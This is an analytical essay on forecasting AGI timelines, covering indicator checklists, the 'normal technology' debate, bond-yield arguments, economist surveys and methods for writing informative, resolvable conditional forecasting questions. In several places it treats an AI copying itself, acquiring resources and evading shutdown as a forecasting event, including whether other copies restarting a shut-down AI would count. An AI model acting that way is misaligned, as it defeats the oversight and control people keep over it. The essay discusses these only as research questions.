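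In the fast scenario, computing power can replace both human-written data and human talent, so it becomes the only input needed for progress. Developers extend the methods that worked for mathematics and code to tasks without right answers. AI also learns to handle messy problems in real-world settings. Newman had no clear idea how that could happen so quickly, but thought the scenario required it. Agents have mixed success in 2025 and spread widely in 2026.

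If AGI was on a fast path, Newman expected major progress on many of his indicators in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026. Slow and unreliable progress on several of them would be strong evidence that AGI was not imminent.

### The checklist at the end of 2026

| Indicator | Evidence by late 2026 | Grade | Open to dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning beyond checkable answers | New mathematics, but METR found none of the models' evaluation designs useful | Not met | Somewhat, because few tests exist |
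| Agents in wide use | Common in programming, less proven elsewhere | Met in software | Yes |
| Long tasks in real work | OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided | Met in AI research | Yes, because companies choose what to report |
| Adoption beyond enthusiasts | Over a billion users, but no model did Epoch AI's work to the standard it expects of employees | Half met | Yes |
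| Fast growth in capital spending | About $410 billion in 2025, and up to $740 billion planned for 2026 | Met | No |
| One major new technique a year | No agreed successor to reasoning models | Unclear | Yes |

Capital spending is the only item that both sides would grade the same way. Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta will grow by about 80% from 2025 to 2026 if the companies carry out their plans. The 2025 total comes from Tom's Hardware. The 2026 total is the sum of the plans Fortune reported in October, using the top of the range for Alphabet and Meta.

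Adoption is harder to grade because Newman asked for AI flexible enough to fit itself into a job, not for a number of users. OpenAI said in September that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, far too many to all be enthusiasts, but wide use doesn't show that a chatbot can do this.

Outsiders may be unable to judge whether the item on new techniques has been met. Newman wanted a fundamentally new method each year, preferably one that lets AI learn continuously, use knowledge stored outside the model, or work reliably for hours. The coding agents of late 2025 can work for hours, so they might count, or they might just be reasoning models with better software around them. OpenAI has disclosed too little about the system behind its October mathematics results for outsiders to tell whether 2026 brought a new method.

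Someone with short timelines could therefore count almost the whole list as met by citing software, while someone with long timelines could count most of it as unmet by citing everything else. The slow scenario's predictions have also failed in places. METR's time horizon long ago passed a few hours, and METR's main estimate for Anthropic implies that AI has more than doubled researchers' speed, though its lower estimates do not necessarily imply this. But the fast scenario required nearly everything to have moved by now. Much of the rest depends on reasoning spreading to work without checkable answers, which has not clearly happened.

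### AI as a "normal technology"

A split between fast progress in software and slow change elsewhere is what Narayanan and Kapoor expected. They compare AI to electricity and think it will matter about as much as the industrial revolution, but over decades. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote talk from July, Narayanan divided the path from invention to economic effect into four stages:

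1. Developers improve the models.
2. Companies build products on them, such as coding agents.
3. Early adopters learn by trial and error how to use the products.
4. Organisations, professions and laws change to suit the technology.

The last stage is the slowest. Factory owners gained little when they replaced steam engines with electric generators. The gains came after they reorganized the whole factory around the assembly line and changed how they hired and trained people, a process that took about 40 years. Narayanan thinks AI has barely begun this stage, even in software engineering.

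Part of the delay may come from the AI itself. Narayanan's team at Princeton measured the reliability of models released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Accuracy and reliability can differ because an agent that is right 70% of the time might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on every task. A firm can use the first kind of agent but mostly can't use the second.

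The other obstacle is Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a job that aren't sped up limit the overall gain. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of software engineers' work. Engineers also decide what to build and take responsibility for it, and these parts of the job seem to be growing. He and Kapoor examined cases where companies blamed layoffs on AI, and found that each company was under financial pressure anyway.

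Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new ability overnight, but diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. Nearly a year after reasoning models came to ChatGPT, less than 1% of users used them on any given day. GPT-5, which chooses a model automatically, then raised the figure sharply. Surveys of professionals can also mislead. Most American doctors reported using AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

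AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI would spread slowly, mainly because most obstacles to adoption come from AI being unlike an employee. A system as reliable and adaptable as a top human would need no new factory layout, because it could do the work the way people already do it.

### What would count against the view

Narayanan has been unusually specific about what would change his mind. In April 2025, Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discussed several possible observations:

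- AI trained on games and simulations turns out to be good at open-ended real tasks. Narayanan said this would count strongly against his claim that the outside world limits the speed of AI development.
- A small team builds an agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell. He called this "super convincing", because he did not expect cost to remain a barrier for long.
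- A general personal assistant that can send emails and book flights works well enough in 2025 or 2026 that people want to use it. That would be "a big shift".
- AI companies start letting AI lead teams, handle procurement and move large sums of money. He said that would substantially change his views on much of what they had discussed.

None of these has clearly happened. In February 2026, ChatGPT's agent was still inventing footnotes when asked to move an article between websites. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games faster than people do, but that is transfer between games. The amount of code AI writes at Anthropic is not evidence that anyone there defers to the AI's judgement, and OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities.

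Long tasks have come closest. In May, Google reported that a team of agents had built an operating system for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) objected that the "single prompt" behind it was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. They still counted it as part of the growing evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

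AI as Normal Technology predicts slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so most news about capability, whether a disappointing model or a breakthrough, should not change anyone's opinion of its view. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the paper, say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. But by July 2026 Narayanan was arguing that even this would not lead automatically to superintelligence or put everyone out of work, and that his framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs.

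### What both sides signed

In a joint statement published by Asterisk in late 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and the AI 2027 team agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. They expect that until then, automating one part of AI research will leave the rest as a bottleneck, and industries will hand over tasks to AI gradually as they come to trust it. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be normal, so the normal-technology view will have failed if companies develop and deploy it within ten years. This is a clear test, but it cannot serve as a leading indicator.

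None of them would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They expected the world in early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025, with most people still employed and AI unable to discover new science on its own.

The last of these may already be wrong. OpenAI's unreleased model produced results on 372 open mathematics problems in October 2026. If mathematics counts as science and the model worked independently enough, both sides were too cautious by more than two years. Since both made the same prediction, its failure would favour neither. They say they are working together on measures that would separate their views sooner.

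### Why slow adoption is weak evidence that AGI is hard

If both sides expect adoption to be slow before AGI, slow adoption should barely change anyone's estimate of how near AGI is. Suppose slow adoption in 2026 has a probability of 0.8 if AGI is near and 0.95 if it is far. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that AGI is near should lower that estimate only to about 46% after seeing slow adoption. Fast adoption would be much more informative because it is four times as likely if AGI is near (0.2 versus 0.05). It would raise the same person's estimate from 50% to 80%.

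Employment figures can fail to show how capable AI is, as in translation. According to Narayanan, AI was almost as good as human translators nearly a decade ago, yet the number of translators has stayed roughly stable.

Cotra gave another reason to expect little visible change. AI companies might put most of their effort into speeding up their own research and do just enough product work to keep investors interested. They might put off building a great personal assistant, for example, because it is hard to build now and would be much easier after an explosion in capabilities. Narayanan thought this unlikely because he believes AI must learn much of what it needs from real use.

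Slow adoption is better evidence that AI lacks the necessary ability where other obstacles are weakest. A hospital may reject a capable AI because of regulation or liability, but an AI company has strong reasons to use its own models, and its staff know how to use them. If even AI companies cannot hand over a kind of work to their models, the models probably aren't capable enough. The evidence is mixed, since OpenAI's agents do well at monitoring training runs but much worse at writing the code that serves models.

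### What spending and revenue measure

Newman watched capital spending because it pays for the computing power that AI needs and shows how confident the big companies are. That confidence is about future profit, and companies can be wrong about it. They may also build data centres mainly because they fear being left behind.

The belief also doesn't have to be about AGI. If a data centre lasts five years and its owner wants a 10% return, $740 billion of spending has to bring in about $195 billion a year after running costs. A technology as important as the internet could earn that much. So someone who agreed with Narayanan about everything could still approve the spending, and the growth in spending is only modest evidence for short timelines.

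Revenue is a closer measure of capability, because customers are more likely to keep paying for something that works. Forecasters' median estimate for the end of 2025 was about half the actual figure. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue passed $100 billion in July 2026, which is less than 0.1% of the world's annual output of roughly $120 trillion. Reaching 10% of world output would take a little over four years if revenue tripled every year and about seven if it doubled, but nobody knows whether either rate will last. A narrow tool that is very good at programming could also earn a lot of money without being close to AGI.

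### The interest-rate argument

Bond prices can indicate what investors as a whole expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that if markets expected transformative AI soon, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high, whether people expected AI to go well or badly. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow against their future income. People who expect that AI might kill everyone also have less reason to save, because they may not live to spend the money. In either case there is less money to lend, so borrowers have to pay higher interest rates.

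A standard formula in economics gives the size of the effect:

r ≈ ρ + γg + h

- r is the real interest rate.
- ρ is impatience, the extra return people want just for waiting.
- g is the expected growth rate of consumption.
- γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer.
- h is the chance of extinction each year.

With time preference (ρ) at 1%, the curvature of utility (γ) at 1 and growth of 2%, the real interest rate is 3%. If people were certain of 30% growth, the rate would be 31%. A 10% yearly risk of extinction would add ten percentage points.

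Investors' uncertainty weakens the signal. Suppose they assign a probability p to people being either dead or so rich, by the time a bond matures in T years, that the repayment is worth almost nothing to them. The bond then loses a fraction p of its value, and its yield rises by −ln(1 − p) / T.

| Chance of transformation before the bond matures | Extra yield, 10-year bond | Extra yield, 30-year bond |
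|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 point |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

Real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when Chow and colleagues wrote their post. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish later developed the argument into an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

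Rates are higher now. The real yield on ten-year US government bonds was 2.91% on 2 December 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*). Lange (2026) reported 2.95% four days later in *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*. The 30-year real yield reached 3.02% in August (Kotok, 2026, *The Scott Bessent Trade*).

Real yields are still low compared with what short timelines would imply. If the ten-year real yield would be 2% without AI, the remaining 0.95 percentage points correspond to about a 9% chance of transformation within ten years. A 50% chance would put the yield near 9%.

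This year's rise in long-term yields is hard to interpret. Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026) reports that the nominal 30-year yield had risen by 0.47 percentage points since January. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found that the rise in ten-year yields since late February was mostly in real rates, but did not give a cause. Government borrowing could explain it, and so could the data-centre boom, because companies that borrow hundreds of billions of dollars push up rates even if lenders aren't thinking about AGI. If expectations of AI explained the entire 0.47 points, the rise would correspond to an increase from zero to about 13% in the probability of transformation within 30 years.

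### Objections to the argument

The most common objection is that bond traders may not have thought about AGI. Chow and colleagues allowed for this, but anyone who believes it should also believe that they can make money by borrowing at today's rates or betting that rates will rise. However, the winnings may arrive when the winner is dead or already too rich to benefit much from them.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can take different forms. The formula assumes that an extra dollar is worth less to people once they are rich. That is plausible if AI brings more of the goods they already have. But if it brings new goods, such as a treatment that adds decades to life, people might want to save for them, which would lower rates.

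People might also fear a long decline. With γ at 1, a dollar is worth twice as much to someone whose consumption has halved. A 10% chance of that outcome would exactly cancel the effect of a 10% chance of transformation on the bond's price. Rates could therefore look ordinary even if people expected both outcomes to be possible, though few people seem to think such a decline is that likely.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) strengthens the original argument. In its model, AI takes over work and the income goes to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, so households compete to be wealthy by then. Under the baseline assumptions, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16% before transformative AI exists, compared with about 3% without the competition. Rates have not risen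 to that level. Two-year US bonds yielded less than 5% in early December, even before subtracting inflation.

### What economists expect if AI progress is rapid

The interest-rate argument also depends on transformative AI making people much richer quickly, which most economists do not expect. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey with economists from several universities and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago.

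Respondents forecast how the US economy would perform, both overall and under three scenarios of AI progress by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance software engineer, paralegal and customer service agent, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person, so this scenario is close to AGI. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. The table shows median forecasts of annual GDP growth.

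| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The median economist thinks that AI better than people at most things would add about one percentage point to growth. Economists are much less sure of this than of their overall forecast, and their median range for the 2040s runs from 1% to 7%. Even the AI experts' median is far below the 30% that some definitions of transformative AI require.

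Karger and colleagues also found that experts differ about the long-run economy mainly because they disagree about the economic effects of highly capable AI, rather than about how soon it will arrive. If that is right, two economists could agree on every capability forecast and still expect very different growth. The sample is small, and its members were younger and more often European than the invited economists as a whole, though the researchers adjusted for experience and location.

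If investors think like these economists, we cannot learn much about AGI from bond yields. A 14% chance of one extra point of growth would raise real rates by only about 0.14 points, too little to distinguish from the effects of inflation fears and government debt. Ordinary rates are good evidence that investors do not expect explosive growth, but they are evidence that investors think AGI is far away only if investors also believe AGI would cause such growth.

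## How to find informative conditional questions and make them resolvable

The economists' growth forecasts were conditional on rapid AI progress. Forecasters can also use conditional questions to find out which near-term events would change their date for AGI. They give a probability of AGI by some year, then say what it would be if a certain event happened and if it did not. The difference shows how much the event matters to their forecast.

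The Forecasting Research Institute has run two projects to find informative conditional questions. Both were about the risk that AI wipes out humanity, or nearly does, rather than how hard AGI is. Their methods also apply to the difficulty of AGI, but their rankings of questions may not.

### Eight weeks of argument

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an eight-week project in 2023 that brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were all experts in the field, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Both groups read background material, argued online and by video, and proposed events that might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

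By the end of the debate, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but hardly anyone had changed their mind. The median sceptic's probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction, or a collapse lasting a million years) by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Six people in that group lowered their forecasts, and three of them credited the attention AI risk had received since GPT-4 came out, not the debate.

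The participants then forecast the answers to their proposed questions, nearly all of which were due to resolve by 2030. They also said what their estimate of the risk would be if the answer was yes. The table shows the median chance of a yes in each group and how informative the question was, as a share of the most informative question possible. The next part explains how to calculate that share.

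| Event | Worried: chance | Worried: share | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 20% | 2.43% | 3% | 0% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 0.43% | 5% | 1.15% |
| METR finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1.35% | 1% | 0.90% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematics problems | 10% | 0.29% | 20% | 0% |
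| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% | 0.48% | 70% | 0% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 | 25% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. An equivalent question about AGI is whether Erdil's median AGI timeline will fall below ten years. People who trust Erdil might learn a lot from the answer, but some evidence would presumably have changed his mind, and it would be better to ask about that evidence directly.

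The mathematics question seems to have resolved already, since its list included the unsolved Millennium Prize problems and AI has now solved at least one. Both groups had thought this unlikely, especially the worried group, but had said it would barely affect their view of the risk. The median worried participant put the risk at 20% if it happened and about 24% if it did not.

Someone forecasting AGI might find the same event much more informative. The two groups gave almost the same probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 (medians of 90% and 88%). They disagreed about what would happen afterwards, so most capability questions unsurprisingly scored low.

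### Calculating what a question is worth

The value of information (VOI) of a smaller question, C, is how much we expect our forecast of a larger question, U, to change when we learn the answer to C. The simplest version of VOI squares the change in the forecast.

Suppose someone gives U a 20% chance and C a 30% chance, and would raise U to 30% if C happened. As with Christiano's promised updates, these numbers also fix the forecast if C does not happen:

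(0.20 − 0.30 × 0.30) / 0.70 = 15.7%

The expected squared change is then

0.30 × (0.30 − 0.20)² + 0.70 × (0.157 − 0.20)² ≈ 0.0043

The most informative question would settle U, moving the forecast to 100% with a probability of 0.2 and to 0% with a probability of 0.8. The expected squared change in the forecast would be 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. The question about C therefore provides 0.0043/0.16, or 2.7%, of the maximum.

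Rosenberg and colleagues used a logarithmic formula instead:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C), P(U))

Here P(U|C) is the probability of U if C happens, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability q is from an old one p:

KL(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The result is the expected improvement in the forecaster's logarithmic score on U from knowing the answer to C. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) explains that the maximum is the entropy of U, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), where p is the current forecast. In the example above, this method gives 2.5% of the maximum, close to the 2.7% from squared changes.

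The two methods differ more when probabilities are small. Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. The logarithmic formula alone still gives the second move a score about nine times as large. The first move scores higher only after the scores are divided by the maximum, at about 5% against 0.8%. With squared changes, the second move scores higher even after this division. The choice of formula matters less for AGI, because many people put the probability of AGI within the next decade or two well away from 0% and 100%.

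### Why dramatic events score low

When VOI is measured with squared changes, it equals the odds of C multiplied by the square of the change in the forecast if C happens. In the example, that is (0.3/0.7) × 0.1², which again gives 0.0043. This shortcut makes it easy to compare different kinds of event for someone who starts at 20%.

| Event | Chance of C | U if C happens | U if it does not | Share of maximum |
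|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately surprising | 30% | 30% | 15.7% | 2.7% |
| Dramatic but unlikely | 1% | 40% | 19.8% | 0.25% |
| Extremely dramatic but unlikely | 1% | 85% | 19.3% | 2.7% |
| Almost certain | 95% | 20.5% | 10.5% | 0.3% |

The second event would double the forecast, but it has only a 1% chance of happening, and if it doesn't happen the forecaster learns almost nothing. It would have to raise the forecast to about 85% to be as informative as the first event. The last event scores low because the forecaster already expects it.

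Among the sceptics in the 2023 project, the median estimate of the risk would rise to 1.3%, thirteen times its starting value, if AI killed at least 10,000 people or did $1 billion of damage, and then caused a much larger disaster within three years. But they gave this only about a 0.25% chance by 2030, and its median share of the maximum was 0.01%. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events "red flags". They are worth monitoring for safety, but they are a poor way to settle an argument by a given date.

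A question about a subject that sounds important can also score zero. In the example included with the data from the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* project, a participant gave a 15% chance to a set of serious AI-assisted cyberattacks. They estimated the risk at 3% and would not change that estimate if the attacks happened, so they would learn nothing about the risk from the answer.

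There is also a limit on how much anyone can expect to change their mind. Someone who gives a claim a 0.1% chance cannot consistently think they are more than 10% likely to ever raise that to 1%. Likewise, someone who gives AGI by 2032 a 10% chance cannot consistently think they are more than 20% likely to reach 50% before then. A sceptic who says that no single question is likely to convince them may therefore just be reasoning consistently.

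### Finding questions by interview

The second project tried to find better questions by interviewing experts one at a time. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. The interview went roughly as follows:

1. The interviewee gives a probability for the ultimate question, which was whether AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100.
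2. They think of events that could happen by an early date, have at least a 10% chance, and would raise that probability a lot.
3. They choose the best one, make it more specific, and say what their new probability would be.
4. They assume that it has happened and repeat the exercise for a later date, usually twice.

The result is a "conditional tree", a chain of events with a forecast at each step. If someone started with a very high estimate, the interviewers instead asked for events that would lower it. Similarly, a person with short AGI timelines could name events that would lengthen them.

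The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. They selected 13 and compared them with the 10 AI questions with the most forecasters on two popular platforms. Eight superforecasters provided the probabilities needed to calculate each question's VOI. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For the 2050 to 2070 questions, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant.

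The ninefold difference in informativeness is less impressive than it sounds because the popular questions scored so low. The best popular question, on whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the main problems of controlling superintelligence, scored 0.28% of the maximum. The best question from the interviews, on whether AI would cause large numbers of deaths by 2050 and meet an ineffective response, scored 6.34%, which would still leave nearly all of a forecaster's uncertainty in place. The comparison is also a little unfair to the platforms, because people use them mainly to forecast events that interest them for their own sake.

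A question's score also depends on the outcome it is meant to predict. A popular question about machines matching human intelligence scored only 0.14% as a guide to extinction, but it would score close to the maximum as a guide to AGI. Anyone who wants good questions about AGI would need to repeat the interviews with an ultimate question about AGI.

McCaslin and colleagues found that interviewees tended to propose dramatic, improbable events, and the interviewers thought they may have encouraged this. When writing the final questions, the team sometimes dropped a condition to make an event more likely. They wished they had asked for the probability of each event during the interview, which would have exposed the problem at once. Interviewing over 20 people and writing 75 questions took considerable resources, so they suggest shorter interviews that produce one or two questions each, perhaps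 with help from language models.

One useful technique was to combine conditions. Several weak signals can be joined with "and", which makes a yes rarer but more convincing. Signals that are strong but narrow can be joined with "or", which makes a yes more likely. Of the ten AI safety questions that joined two different themes, eight used "and". A forecaster who distrusts benchmarks might learn little about AGI from a month-long time horizon alone, but much more if there were also evidence of good research judgement.

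### Questions that bring two people closer

A question can be informative to two people without reducing their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore paired each sceptic with each worried participant, making 121 pairs, and calculated how far apart each pair would be, on average, after each question resolved. The question about METR did best, with the largest expected reduction in disagreement for 49 of the pairs.

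The following figures are for a typical pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (worried) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds the capabilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The researchers weighted the last two rows using a probability of about 22%, a compromise between Blake's and Yael's. On their logarithmic measure, the question should remove 5.35% of the disagreement. They report this as 1.2 points, which is 5.35% of the 22.7-point gap. Averaging the gaps directly gives a reduction of about 1.0 point.

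Most of this small convergence would come from the case where METR reports no such capabilities by the deadline. Yael will then worry less, while Blake's level of concern will stay the same. If METR does find them, the two will disagree more.

The table also shows why convergence is hard to arrange. Each person's average later forecast must equal their present one. If Blake and Yael gave the METR finding the same probability, the expected gap between them would not change, as long as the higher forecast stayed higher. The gap shrinks on average only because Blake thinks the finding is less likely than Yael does. A question meant to settle a dispute must therefore have answers to which the two sides give different probabilities.

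Some questions would increase disagreement. If the five safety researchers do not become less worried, people who trust them will worry more, while the sceptics, most of whom said they would ignore the result either way, will not change their views. By the same measure, this question would widen the disagreement between a typical pair by about 10%.

A critic wrote in *The Rationale Shaped Hole at the Heart of Forecasting* that the project had done better than others at showing the models behind people's forecasts, but concluded: "I can’t use these cruxes to update my models of the world." The complaint is fair because readers can see from a number that someone would update on METR's findings, but not why, and they need the reason to decide whether to do the same. Anyone who promises an update should publish the reasoning with it.

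### How questions fail to resolve

Even an informative question is useless if nobody can agree on the answer. The forecasting projects described so far have run into most of the causes of such disagreement, which are usually easy to prevent.

The measure a question relies on may disappear, as it did when OpenAI dropped the persuasion category that the AI Digest survey had asked about. That question needed a second source, or a judge allowed to apply OpenAI's old definition.

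The score may change after the question closes. Epoch AI first reported a best 2025 score of 66.3% on OSWorld, the test of simple computer tasks, and later corrected it to 72.6%. The median forecast was 60%, so the correction doubled the forecasters' error. If the question had been whether AI would pass 70%, the correction would have changed the answer from no to yes. The rules should name a date after which corrections no longer count.

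A question may depend on a score too high for the benchmark to measure. The maximum scores on RE-Bench's seven tasks average 1.82, and some respondents forecast more than that, probably without having checked the maximum. A measure can also become unreliable below its formal maximum. METR's older tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so a question about reaching 100 hours could not have resolved on those tasks, whatever the models could do.

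The deadline may be vague. Questions in the 2023 project said "by 2030", "by January 1, 2030" or "by December 31, 2030", which could differ by a year. If time horizons keep growing tenfold a year, they would be ten times longer by the last of these dates than by the first. Two versions of the METR question had different deadlines. The worried group's median was 40% on the version that said "by 2030", which they spent about ten minutes on, and 25% on the version that ran to the end of 2030, which they spent an hour on. The later deadline should have raised the probability, so the extra thought or the other changes in wording must have outweighed that effect.

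A question's wording may allow two readings. One question depended on METR finding that AI could "successfully evade being deactivated" outside the laboratory. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether it was enough for other copies of the AI to start replacements when one was shut down, or whether the AI had to break into secure computing clusters, which would be far harder. The olympiad bet had similar ambiguities, but the two men could settle those by asking each other.

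One side may not trust the judge. For a question about whether anyone had found a theoretical solution to the problem of controlling AI, the worried group chose the experts who would decide. Both groups gave such a solution a 5% chance, but the median sceptic would have ignored the experts' answer. A better model is the panel the researchers planned for a question about regulation, with equal numbers of nominees from each side. They also planned for judges becoming unavailable. One question in the interview project depended on whether the researcher Joe Carlsmith would say that a certain kind of AI existed, and they named a panel to decide if he could not be asked.

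### A panel that predicts its own votes

Distant or fuzzy questions may have no outside source to resolve them. One solution is to ask forecasters to predict each other's judgements, which *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* calls reciprocal scoring. This can reward careful answers long before anyone knows the truth, but also shared mistakes.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel used a related method in 2025. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would then choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The Forecasting Research Institute at first presented these averages as the experts' probabilities for the scenarios.

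Critics pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. Someone who is 99% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" and someone who is 51% sure of it would both answer 30%. Or suppose a panellist gives a 51% chance of explosive progress that nobody could miss, and otherwise expects no progress. They would expect the vote for "rapid" to be close to either 100% or 0%. Their best answer is 51% if the scoring rule penalises squared errors and 100% if it penalises absolute errors, even though their beliefs are the same.

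In early December 2025, the institute changed the report to give the percentage of the panel that the average expert expected to choose each scenario, but it kept the method. One of the researchers defended the method as a way to reward answers to a question that no official source could settle, and said the panel's other questions were more conventional.

The second complaint was about the content of the scenarios. Even in the "slow" one, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and could plan and book a family's week-long holiday. One critic thought this was close to AGI, and objected that panellists could not choose anything slower. The researcher replied that panellists only had to choose the *best* match, which covers slower outcomes too, and that some of them believed the slow scenario had already happened. If people disagree that much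 about what AI can do today, their votes in 2030 may reflect different readings of the scenarios as much as different views of AI.

The panel's median date of 2050 for AGI is easier to interpret because it is the date of one event, but it also depends on when panellists would agree that AGI existed. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2035, followed by a long argument about whether it counts, should give a date later than 2035.

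### Conditional forecasts are not causal effects

People often read a conditional forecast as a claim about what an event would cause. In the 2023 project, participants gave their probability of catastrophe "conditional on" each event. Some might have imagined only that event changing. Judging by their explanations, most considered what else would be true in a world where the event happened.

These can point in opposite directions. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be near or far off, and strict regulation is more likely if it is near, because people can see AI advancing quickly.

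| | AGI is near | AGI is far off |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of strict regulation | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of AGI by 2032 with regulation | 50% | 5% |
| Chance of AGI by 2032 without it | 70% | 10% |

Regulation makes AGI by 2032 less likely in both worlds, but it is also evidence that we are in the first world. The chance of AGI by 2032 is therefore 41% with regulation (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 5%) and only 22% without it.

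The same problem came up in response to the interview project. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary was surprised that experts seemed to consider extinction more than twice as likely after a "warning shot" from AI, since a scare might lead governments to act. The scare could reduce the danger and also show that it had been greater than people thought.

The broader reading is right for judging how hard AGI is, because a signal is meant to show which world we are in, but it is wrong for choosing policies. Question writers should state which reading they intend, or forecasters on the same side may give opposite answers for reasons unrelated to AI. When the 2023 participants considered a year in which the world economy grew by more than 15%, some thought it would show that people could control powerful AI, and others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close.

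### The forecast that nobody scores

If the condition in a conditional question isn't met, the forecast is void. Someone who gives the condition a 1% chance therefore has little reason to think hard about what would follow, and can promise a huge change of mind with almost no chance of being held to it. In 2023, the median sceptic said that the METR finding would multiply their estimate of the risk by ten, but gave that finding a 1% chance.

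It helps to ask for the probability of U both if C happens and if it doesn't, because one of the two forecasts will always apply. Asking for both also lets us check whether a forecaster's answers are consistent. Rosenberg and colleagues asked only for the forecast if C happened and calculated the other. Suppose someone gives U a 20% chance, C a 50% chance, and U a 45% chance if C happens. The chance of U if C doesn't happen would then have to be (0.20 − 0.50 × 0.45)/0.50, which is −5%. The three answers can't all be right, and the forecaster needs to know that before publishing them.

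Once a condition resolves, scoring the forecast that still applies can take a very long time, because the larger question in both projects runs to 2100. Researchers can check much sooner whether forecasters change their minds as they said they would. McCaslin and colleagues suggest going back to them as questions resolve in 2030.

### A complete pair of questions about AGI

The pair below applies these rules to the question of whether AI's skill at checkable work will extend to work that needs judgement. It builds on METR's November 2026 finding that none of the AI-designed evaluations were useful, and adds the human comparison that finding lacked.

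| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Condition | In a blind test, graders judge at least 30 evaluation designs by one AI system and 30 by professional AI researchers, all working from the same briefs. The AI meets the condition if at least as large a share of its designs is useful. |
| System allowed | Any AI built by 31 December 2027, whether or not the public can use it. Nobody may choose among its designs before grading. |
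| Outcome, asked twice | If the AI meets the condition, will there be AGI by 31 December 2032? If it does not, will there be? |
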